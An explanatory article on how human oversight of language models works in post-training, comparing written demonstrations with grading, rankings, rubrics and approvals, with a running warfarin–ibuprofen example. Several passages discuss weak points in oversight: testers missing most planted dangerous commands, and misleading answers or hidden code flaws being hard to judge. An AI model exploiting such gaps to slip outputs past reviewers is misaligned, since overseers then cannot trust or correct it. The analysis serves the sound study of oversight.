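# Writing Answers or Grading Them: What the Change in Human Work Does to Oversight of AI

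## Two ways people supervise a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, which gives it fluency and broad general knowledge but does not make it answer questions helpfully or truthfully. For example, it may follow a medical question with more questions, as a web page might. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training, where most of the deliberate human supervision happens. People either write the answers the model should give or judge answers it has already written.

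Developers have moved much of the human work from writing answers to judging the model's answers. This matters for oversight because a writer starts with only the question, while a judge starts with the model's answer. An overseer, meaning anyone whose writing or judgment a developer uses to train or test a model or approve its output, may do both kinds of work in one afternoon. But what the overseer notices may differ a good deal between the two, and so may what the model can learn from them.

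### One question, handled both ways

Suppose a patient types, "I take warfarin. Can I use ibuprofen for my back?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding.

In the first arrangement, a pharmacist sees only the question and writes the reply she would want the patient to get. She writes that the patient should ask whoever prescribed the warfarin before taking ibuprofen, because the two together can cause bleeding. She adds that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller, though regular use can also strengthen warfarin's effect, and that black stools or a spreading bruise need urgent attention. Her reply is a demonstration, an answer that a person writes from scratch for a model to imitate.

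The developer then applies supervised fine-tuning, which steps through the pharmacist's reply piece by piece. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece she wrote more probable. After thousands of such replies, the model tends to answer the way its demonstrators do, even on questions they never saw.

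In the second arrangement, the same pharmacist sees the question and two candidate replies written by the model. Candidate A recommends ibuprofen for a few days, with food. Candidate B warns about bleeding and tells the patient to ring a pharmacist, but offers no alternative painkiller and no warning signs. She picks B, perhaps in half a minute. This is grading, which here means any judgment of an existing answer. She writes nothing, so the developer learns only that she preferred B to A.

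One such choice is not much use alone, so the developer collects many thousands and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would grade a new answer. The reward model takes in a question and a reply and outputs a single number. Training raises the number for replies people preferred and lowers it for the ones they rejected. The usual formula, Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a reply to a new question, the reward model scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. Nobody needs to read the replies at this stage, so the pharmacist's judgment affects them only through the reward model's approximation of it. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human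 feedback, or RLHF.

Her choice means only that she judged B better than A. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. The pharmacist chose B despite its two gaps. If both answers had recommended ibuprofen, her instructions would still have required her to pick one.

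### How InstructGPT divided the work

Before researchers applied RLHF to chatbots, they used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to train models that summarize text. Most accounts of RLHF start with InstructGPT, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built in 2022 from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in unusual detail. About 40 contractors did the labelling after passing a screening test.

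The contractors first wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model), and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked model outputs, four to nine at a time, for 33,207 training prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team ran reinforcement learning on 31,144 more prompts without human labels, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

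The usual figures, 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 comparisons, understate how much the work already leaned toward grading. Each of the 33,000 was a ranking of four to nine outputs, which contains between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs to learn from. The figure of 13,000 is generous, because early on contractors wrote each instruction with a few worked examples, and the team sampled different sets of those examples to make several training items from it. Many demonstrations were also short. Half of those for contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, while those for customers' prompts averaged 88.

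The contractors preferred the model trained with grading to the one trained only on written demonstrations. They liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt, then the model trained on demonstrations, and they most liked the model that was also trained with reinforcement learning. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had about the same preferences. However, these results use people's grades to judge a method that was itself based on people's grades, and two of the training contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

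Written demonstrations still influenced which outputs contractors ranked, because most of those outputs came from models already trained on the demonstrations. When Meta built Llama 2 in 2023, it found that the model's answers were often comparable to the hand-written ones, so it shifted effort towards grading.

### Between writing and grading

Most human work on models now falls between writing an answer from scratch and grading one with a single click. The table orders the main forms of this work by how much of the content comes from the person, with the warfarin question as the example.

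| Form of work | What the person sees | What the person hands back |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The question | A complete reply |
| Writing a rubric | The question, sometimes a sample answer | A checklist that any good reply must satisfy |
| Written feedback | The question and one reply | "Say which painkiller is safer" |
| Reviewing (editing a draft) | The question and one reply | The same reply with its errors fixed |
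| Ranking | The question and several replies | An order, such as B over A |
| Rating | The question and one reply | A score, say 4 out of 7, or a thumbs up |
| Approving | A reply or a proposed action | Yes or no |

Written feedback is the least familiar of these. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a person comments on a model's draft, the model produces several revisions, a scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the selected revisions. The person suggests what to change but doesn't write the revision, so the method needs a capable model. On a toy task, removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the three smaller versions between 1% and 9%.

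The grading interface limits what a person can pass on. Lambert describes interfaces on which graders mark how strongly they prefer one reply, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce even the eight-point answer to a win or loss before training the reward model. A pharmacist who thinks reply A is dangerous and one who finds it a bit curt would then both be recorded as preferring reply B, with no difference in strength.

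The rubric is hard to classify as writing or grading because someone writes it, often before seeing any candidate answer, but it is used only for grading. It has become important enough to need a closer look.

### What the human work consists of now

Outsiders know only roughly how the work is now divided. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers' documents list the kinds of work but not the amount of each.

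Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists three jobs for crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Writing example answers is not among them. Anthropic's notice on model training, though, describes both human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt and fine-tuning on examples of appropriate outputs. It doesn't specify who writes the examples, and some probably come from other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that experienced professionals created to represent real knowledge work, and it also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. So models are still trained on demonstrations, but an earlier model can now write them in place of a human expert.

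Much of the expert writing has gone into rubrics. Reinforcement learning does well on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether code runs or a sum is right, but there is no comparable check for a financial analysis or a reply about warfarin. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, propose filling this gap with a separate checklist for each question. For the warfarin question, the list might have four items: the reply states the bleeding risk, advises against ibuprofen without medical advice, names a safer painkiller, and gives the warning signs. An AI grader marks each item pass or fail. In the simple version described in *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of items passed, so candidate B would earn 0.5. Other versions weight the items or subtract points for forbidden content.

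In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. Once the criteria existed, an AI grader supplied every score during training, with no further human grading, for about $12 in all. The trained model's average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though the 0.795 is somewhat inflated because it belongs to the best of ten checkpoints on those same prompts.

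Results on health questions look better. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports a relative improvement of up to 28% over training on simple overall ratings, and results at least as good as those from grading against expert-written reference answers. Scale AI also found that rubrics made with expert guidance trained better models than rubrics an AI wrote alone. The company sells expert labour, so it has an interest in that finding, but the comparison shows that AI-written rubrics are already a realistic alternative.

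One job can include both writing and grading. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes Katya, a former content marketer who took work with the data company Mercor. Several hundred people on her project invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours. The project stopped without warning two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it was cancelled. Her next job from Mercor was to evaluate other people's conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

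Constitutional AI moves some human effort even further from individual answers. A model criticizes and revises its own replies using written principles, and the pairs of original and revised replies are used in place of human choices. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) describes the annotator's effort as moving "upstream", from labelling outputs to defining principles.

The newest form of oversight is deciding which actions a model may take, and it has little to do with training. Models now work as agents that run commands and change files as well as write text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked its user before each command or file change. Users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude put forward, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now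 the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. The agent goes back to asking the user for each approval only when the check keeps blocking it.

### Four measures of oversight

We can learn little about the quality of oversight from a 97% approval rate alone. If 97% of the commands were harmless, that rate could be exactly right. To judge the overseer, we need to know which outputs were wrong, which requires a gold label, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a model or a reviewer.

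With gold labels in hand, two error rates follow. Undercorrection is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Overcorrection is the share of right outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. Anthropic measured the first by slipping one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 143, which puts undercorrection at 86%. (They were working in a test environment with no code of their own at stake, and that may have made them less careful than they would be at home.)

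A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 drug questions correctly, and a reviewer catches four of the ten wrong answers but also rejects nine of the correct ones. Her undercorrection rate is 60% and her overcorrection rate is 10%. She agrees with the gold label on 85 of the 100 answers, while someone who approved everything without reading would agree on 90.

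The third measure, omissions noticed, is the number of things the overseer spots that an answer should contain but doesn't. Omissions need their own count because the usual forms of grading aren't designed to find them. Every sentence in candidate B is true, so a reviewer checking for errors would pass it, and a ranking would record only that it beat A. A rubric would catch the missing painkiller if its writer had thought of painkillers beforehand.

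The fourth is how much information the person's judgment adds beyond what the model supplied, and it is the hardest to measure. The reviewer with the 85% score adds some. Of the 13 replies she rejects, four are wrong, about 31%, compared with 10% of all replies, so her rejections would be a sensible place to check again. If she had rejected good and bad replies at the same rate, her verdicts would carry no information about correctness. But even a useful verdict can come from the model rather than from her. If she approves a reply because the model attached a persuasive explanation, her approval mostly repeats the model's opinion, and a developer who treats it as independent confirmation counts that opinion twice.

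## What a written answer and a grade each teach the model

Training uses one formula for the pharmacist's written reply and another for her choice of candidate B. Much of what each can teach the model follows from its formula.

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the imitation loss, a sum over the tokens of her reply:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token in position t of her reply, and π is the probability the model gives that token after the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose she writes "bleeding" where the model gave that word a probability of 5%. The word adds 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.1. But if she opens with "Hello" and the model gave that word 5% too, it also adds 3.0. The formula gives the bleeding risk no extra weight for being the point of the reply.

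A grade enters through the Bradley–Terry model, where r is the reward model's number for a reply:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two replies have equal rewards, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply about 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If B's reward was one point higher and the pharmacist picks B, the loss is 0.31. If she picks A, the loss is 1.31 and training changes the scores more. Only the difference between the rewards matters, because adding a constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, as *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) points out. Two excellent replies with rewards of 9 and 8 give the same 73% as two dangerous ones with rewards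 of −8 and −9.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which puts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

### How much information each one carries

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice between two replies carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If the reward model already gives B a 73% chance of being chosen, the pharmacist's choice carries 0.84 bits on average. Four replies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking of four carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from the others. Even if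 all 33,207 of InstructGPT's training rankings had covered nine outputs, together they would have carried at most about 610,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes.

A demonstration can carry far more information than a grade. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the upper limit at log V bits per token, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 17 bits. Real text carries much less because it is more predictable, but a 100-token reply would still carry 100 bits if the model gave each token a probability of one half.

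The gap between how much information a written answer and a grade give the model widens as answers get longer. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that the information from supervised training grows with the number of tokens, while reward training provides roughly one bit per attempt, regardless of length. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an agent that produces more than a million tokens before receiving a single pass or fail gets less than one bit per million tokens.

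Reward training works despite these figures in large part because most of the bits in a demonstration are about wording. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that imitation can't separate the useful features of an answer from the incidental ones, so the model has to store both. A reward gives very little information, but over many attempts the features that earn it recur and the rest cancel out.

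One experiment tested this by limiting how many numbers training could change in a model with seven billion of them. The model started at 76% on school maths problems. With 13 adjustable numbers, reward training raised its score to 91% and imitation raised it to 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer, which is a much cleaner signal than a person's opinion. A pharmacist's grades also depend on tone and length, so the incidental features wouldn't cancel out as well.

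The same observation has changed how researchers treat demonstrations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes an "information-density gap", in which about a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations can rival a large, loosely filtered set. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) proposes weighting each token by how much task-specific information it carries, as estimated by a frozen copy of the starting model. Such a scheme should give "bleeding" more weight than "Hello".

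### The imitation ceiling

Imitation can teach only what somebody can write down. It cannot teach "anything you can only judge", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, and a model that copies a demonstrator can at best match the demonstrator.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model purely to imitate chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did this when sampled at low temperature, which favours the model's most probable moves. Similarly, if ten pharmacists write the training answers and each makes a different mistake, the model's most probable answer may contain none of those mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect "skill denoising" and list two other ways a model can outperform the people it learns from, skill selection and skill generalization. However, denoising does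 not add a point that all ten pharmacists leave out.

Grading can pass the ceiling more directly, because the pharmacist may recognise a clearer explanation than she could have written. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out how far this can go. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

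new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose 2% of the model's replies to questions like the warfarin one include the warning signs of bleeding, and the reward model gives those replies one extra point. The odds start at 1 to 49. With β at 0.2, training multiplies them by e⁵, about 148, so they become about 3 to 1 and the model gives the warning 75% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how a rare behaviour can suddenly become the usual one. Because training multiplies the old probability, it can't make a behaviour common if that probability is effectively zero. Li and Liu call this kind of improvement elicitation, as opposed to creating a new capability, and they point out that imitation can do either, depending on where the demonstrations come from.

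### The limit set by the candidates

The jump from 2% to 75% depends on the assumption that the reward model had already learned to value the warning. It has to learn this from grades, and it can do so only if some candidate answers include the warning and others don't.

If a share p of the model's replies include the warning, the chance that exactly one of two independently drawn replies includes it is 2p(1 − p). When p is 2%, that is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9%. In 1,000 comparisons, the pharmacist would see about 960 pairs in which neither reply includes the warning, 39 in which one does, and fewer than one in which both do. When neither does, she may know that both replies are incomplete, but she can't record that by choosing between them.

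| Share of replies with the warning | Pairs that differ on it | Sets of nine that differ on it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 61% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Even the 39 useful pairs are noisy. If the warning is worth one point and the replies are otherwise equally good, she prefers the one with the warning about 29 times and the other about 10 times. That is all the evidence 1,000 grades contain about the warning. A pharmacist who writes 1,000 replies and thinks of the warning in 60% of them supplies 600 examples of it. (People overlook things when they write as well, and seeing an answer first may make that worse, but this limit would hold for a grader who overlooked nothing.)

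An experiment with one person's emails is an extreme case of this limit. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) had one of their team write four demonstrations and grade 500 pairs of model outputs. Their method, DITTO, gets many comparisons from a few demonstrations by treating each one as preferred to anything the model writes, including outputs from earlier stages of its training. Training on the 500 graded pairs alone never brought the model close to the writer's style, because none of the graded outputs were close to it. Grading helped when the outputs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 pairs still weren't enough to match DITTO. The experiment tested only one writer's style, using 20 outputs, and for personal style the demonstrations are the standard by definition. The difference is probably unusually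 large.

### Getting missing content in

The most obvious remedy is to show more varied candidates. If a second model gives the warning 40% of the time, pairing its replies with the first model's raises the share of pairs that differ from 3.9% to 40%. But Lambert explains that grades work best when the candidates come from the model in training or a close relative, since each family of models has its own tendencies. Drawing more replies from the same model also helps, because a batch of 64 includes at least one with the warning 73% of the time. However, no grader will read 64 replies to each question, and an automatic filter would need a way to identify the warning as important before it could pick out the right replies to show.

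Editing avoids this problem. If the pharmacist adds a warning about black stools to candidate B, the edited reply is a demonstration, and pairing it with the original gives a comparison in which only the warning differs. People who are free to edit can change a lot. In a study with 16 participants, Shaikh and colleagues found that the emails people submitted differed from GPT-4's drafts by nearly half on average. People can also use written feedback to name something that no candidate contains.

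Once somebody has written "gives the warning signs" on a rubric, the AI grader checks every reply the model produces in training and rewards the 2% that give them. This solves half of the problem, because the model still has to produce such replies. A common method draws several replies to each question and scores each against the group's average. With eight replies to a question, about 15% of the groups contain at least one warning, and in the other 85% that rubric item has no effect. That can be enough over tens of thousands of questions, but if the model never gives the warning, no amount of training against the rubric will produce it.

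For this reason, developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations before they start on grades. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed fine-tuning on demonstrations before its outputs were well formed enough to grade. But *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that if the model explores too little during reinforcement learning, it may forget what it learned only from demonstrations, or never use it.

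### Ratings and choices give different verdicts

So far a grade has meant a choice between two replies. The pharmacist could instead score each reply separately, but the reply she scores higher is often not the one she would choose. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single replies and, independently, choices between the same replies in pairs, with ties allowed. The ratings and choices disagreed in about 60% of 500 human comparisons.

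In most of these disagreements, about 45% of all comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising on a seven-point scale where most replies score above the middle. Only 14% of comparisons were outright reversals, in which the higher-rated reply lost the direct choice. In one reversal, people choosing between two replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the dense reply marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions.

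Those differences could come from having different people do the two jobs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ruled this out by having the same 33 graduate students both rate and choose, at different times, on 720 pairs. A student's ratings implied the same verdict as their own direct choice 60% of the time and contradicted it 12% of the time. Two different students making the same direct choice agreed 59% of the time and contradicted each other 19% of the time. So changing the form of the question altered the verdict nearly as much as changing the person. The pairs that were difficult to rate also differed from those that were difficult to choose between. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are better data than ratings, although developers commonly assume they are.

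The form of the grade can also decide which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by an AI, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. People then compared the picked replies with those of a fixed rival model. When people chose between replies directly, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. With 553 test questions, that 1-point difference is noise, so the clear lead of the reward model trained on choices disappeared when people graded with ratings.

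Relying on choices alone also has a theoretical weakness, because choices don't record how much better one reply is than another. For example, a model might have three ways of answering medical questions but have to use the same one for all of them, because it can't tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. The numbers are the value of each answer to the patient.

| Way of answering | Harmless question | Another harmless question | Warfarin question | Total |
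|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Careful answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Only "ask your doctor" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The brief answer beats each of the others on two questions out of three, so training on choices teaches the model to give it. The careful answer is more valuable overall, but it loses narrowly on two questions, and its large win over the brief answer on warfarin counts no more than a narrow one would. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses an example of this form to introduce a general proof. For any pretrained model and any training method, there are some ways of valuing answers for which even unlimited, error-free choices leave the model well short of the best it could have become. The possible shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies available to the model.

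This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary set of choices loses. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people should give scores, but the rating experiments make that less appealing, since people's scores are no more consistent than their choices. Training on the strength of preference that many graders already mark would cost less.

### What the same budget buys

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compares the two kinds of data most directly. It reports more than 1,000 training runs on models of under 10 billion parameters, covering summarization, general helpfulness, precise instructions and school maths. Each run divided up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and graded pairs. The model learned from the demonstrations first, then from the pairs using DPO.

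With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more, the best mixtures had more graded pairs than demonstrations, often three to one. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. Leaving out demonstrations entirely hurt results, most of all in maths, where the untrained model often gave a bare answer with no working. Ten thousand graded pairs didn't teach it the required layout, but giving a tenth of the budget to demonstrations did, and scores rose by 15–20%. The drift penalty is probably why graded pairs alone failed, since working through a problem step by step was too far from the model's starting habits.

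These results assume that a demonstration and a graded pair cost the same. Published prices for human work are fairly close, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried cost ratios from ten to one down to one to five, and in most cases it was still better to spend most of a large budget on graded pairs after some initial demonstrations. Expert work would favor graded pairs even more, because a single ideal answer took hours on the Mercor project.

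But they measured success by accuracy, by compliance with instructions, or by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's reply to a reference. A warning that only a few replies need, and that almost never appears, would hardly affect these scores. For such content, the calculation at 2% is still the better guide, and it favours having someone write the answer, or at least edit it.

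## Whether judging an answer is easier than writing one

The calculations so far assumed that the pharmacist can usually tell which of two different replies is better. Developers rely on grading largely because they expect people to find this easier than writing a good reply. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, summed up the idea as "evaluation is easier than generation" and based a research plan on it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposes that AI should do most of the research on making AI safe while people check the results, which saves effort only if checking the research is easier than doing it.

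### The case for grading

Most of Leike's examples come from ordinary life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If companies learned nothing from these assessments, Leike argues, those that skipped them would outcompete the rest. He also gives nutritional supplements as a case where judging fails. Buyers can't tell what a supplement contains without a laboratory, and poor products often flood the market.

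His main figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, though much of that agreement would be expected by chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. The real committees got about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Even when they agreed, both could have been wrong.

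In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) draw on their experience of building a model to explain why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations but collected more than a million comparisons. Many of the team had preferred demonstrations at first. But people differ a lot in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns their poor answers along with the good ones. The team thought that a model trained by imitation could write only as well as the best writers, but that people could compare answers "beyond their own writing competencies", much as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting. After examining 180 examples by hand, the team also found that the model's answers were often as good as those written by people.

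The 180 examples are a good reason to stop paying for more demonstrations of the same quality, although the team doesn't give a number for "often". Later versions of the model also gave fewer and fewer bad answers, as we would expect if graders can spot a bad one. But neither finding tests whether people can judge answers that are better than any they could write. Touvron and colleagues rely mainly on the comparison with art to argue that they can.

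A more specific reason to expect judging to be easier comes from psychology. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to the long-studied difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list, which may depend on partly separate mental processes. The pharmacist might not think of paracetamol while writing an answer, but might immediately recognize that it belongs when a candidate answer mentions it.

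### What the comparison with NP problems shows

Leike also gives a formal example, the class of problems called NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Sudoku with grids of any size is a familiar case. Filling in a huge grid may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by going through its rows, columns and boxes. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems.

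However, a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. So the comparison shows that some easily checked tasks are hard to do, but not that medical replies are easy to check. A finished grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a similarly short proof, for puzzles in general, that one has none. The pharmacist faces the same imbalance. If someone tells her that a reply gets a dose wrong, she can look it up in a minute, but she can't look up whether the whole reply is free of errors and includes everything important.

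For some tasks, judging is clearly harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop. The writer needs only one example and can choose an easy one, while the judge has to handle any program. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar argument about test questions. The more correct answers a question has, the easier it is to produce one, but a judge still has to separate borderline right answers from wrong ones. This applies to the warfarin question, which has a great many acceptable replies.

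The usual response is that the judge may refuse whatever is hard to check. If she can't tell whether a program stops, she can ask for one without loops, which obviously stops. The pharmacist could likewise reject any reply that makes a claim without a source she can look up. This works well when an overseer is approving outputs, because rejecting a draft only means another attempt is needed. It deliberately increases overcorrection, since some of the rejected replies will be right. It is less useful for ranking, where her instructions require her to choose between A and B even if she can't properly check either.

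Refusing also works only if she can recognise that something is hard to check, and a program that looks simple can still contain a trick. Leike accepts that answers built to mislead may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. He also thinks that if people must review code before running it, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. His main remedy is to help the judge. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that a second model could point out possible bugs, because confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. That is convincing for any single bug, but confirming the bugs a model points out doesn't tell an overseer whether it missed others.

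So the general argument doesn't settle much. It combines three claims that need separate evidence: that judging takes less time than writing, that it is more accurate, and that it works on answers the judge lacks the skill to write.

### Whether judging takes less time

For long professional tasks, judging is faster than writing, but by less than the conference example suggests. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real assignments from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Across 220 tasks, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes on average and grading took 109. The experts reported their working times themselves, while software logged the grading times. Writing therefore took about four times as long as judging, compared with more than 80 times for Leike's conference papers.

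An expert who rejects a draft still has to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total time for an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and starts again from scratch if it is worse than what the expert would have produced:

| Model | Drafts better than the expert's work | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
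| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the work, so using a model saves time only if more than 27% of its drafts are good enough. With GPT-4o, the expert would have finished sooner working without the model. With GPT-5, letting the expert try repeatedly raises the speedup to 1.39 times.

These models are now old, and today's would do better. But even a model that was instant and always right would make this process only 3.7 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) puts the speedup from GPT-5 at 1.12 to 3.6 times, depending on how much work it takes to fix a failed draft. The 109 minutes may overstate how long it takes to approve a single piece of work, since the graders were ranking two or more against each other.

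Short medical answers allow a more direct comparison. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts of others, and told the model how to change the rest. Writing took an average of 52 seconds per answer and editing took 28. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing. The unchanged drafts must have taken about 21 seconds each, so the whole saving came from drafts the doctors read and left alone. When they changed a draft by giving the model instructions, it took 85 seconds, longer than writing.

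On longer documents, the time spent reading a draft can cancel out the time saved by not writing it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, yet they reported no significant saving of time. They were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted notes and patient messages in about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and consulting includes questioning the patient, so the figure doesn't isolate the difference between writing and reviewing.

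### What the Dartmouth study estimated

The largest study of drafted replies to patients, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), didn't measure how long anyone took. It used about 146,000 conversations from a hospital's messaging system, with 144,000 reserved for training models. The test sets, of 100 to 300 messages each, came from the remaining 2,000.

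For each test message, a clinician had written a reply without seeing the AI draft. A separate model checked each sentence of that reply for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the reply counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion. The score combines the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers with the share of the draft that the reply supports, so a score of 1 would mean the draft needed no editing.

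The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro given instructions on what good replies contain, covered 43% of the clinicians' content, but only 20% of its own content matched theirs. It scored 0.26, and the best small model scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

They also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and it scored 0.24. This suggests the method overstates the editing a draft would need in practice. A doctor is unlikely to rewrite three-quarters of a colleague's good reply just because she would have worded it differently, and the eye doctors left three-quarters of their drafts untouched. But the method also leaves out the time spent reading the draft, which was most of the work for the eye doctors. So the 25–26% isn't an estimate of time saved, and it could be too high or too low as a guide to effort.

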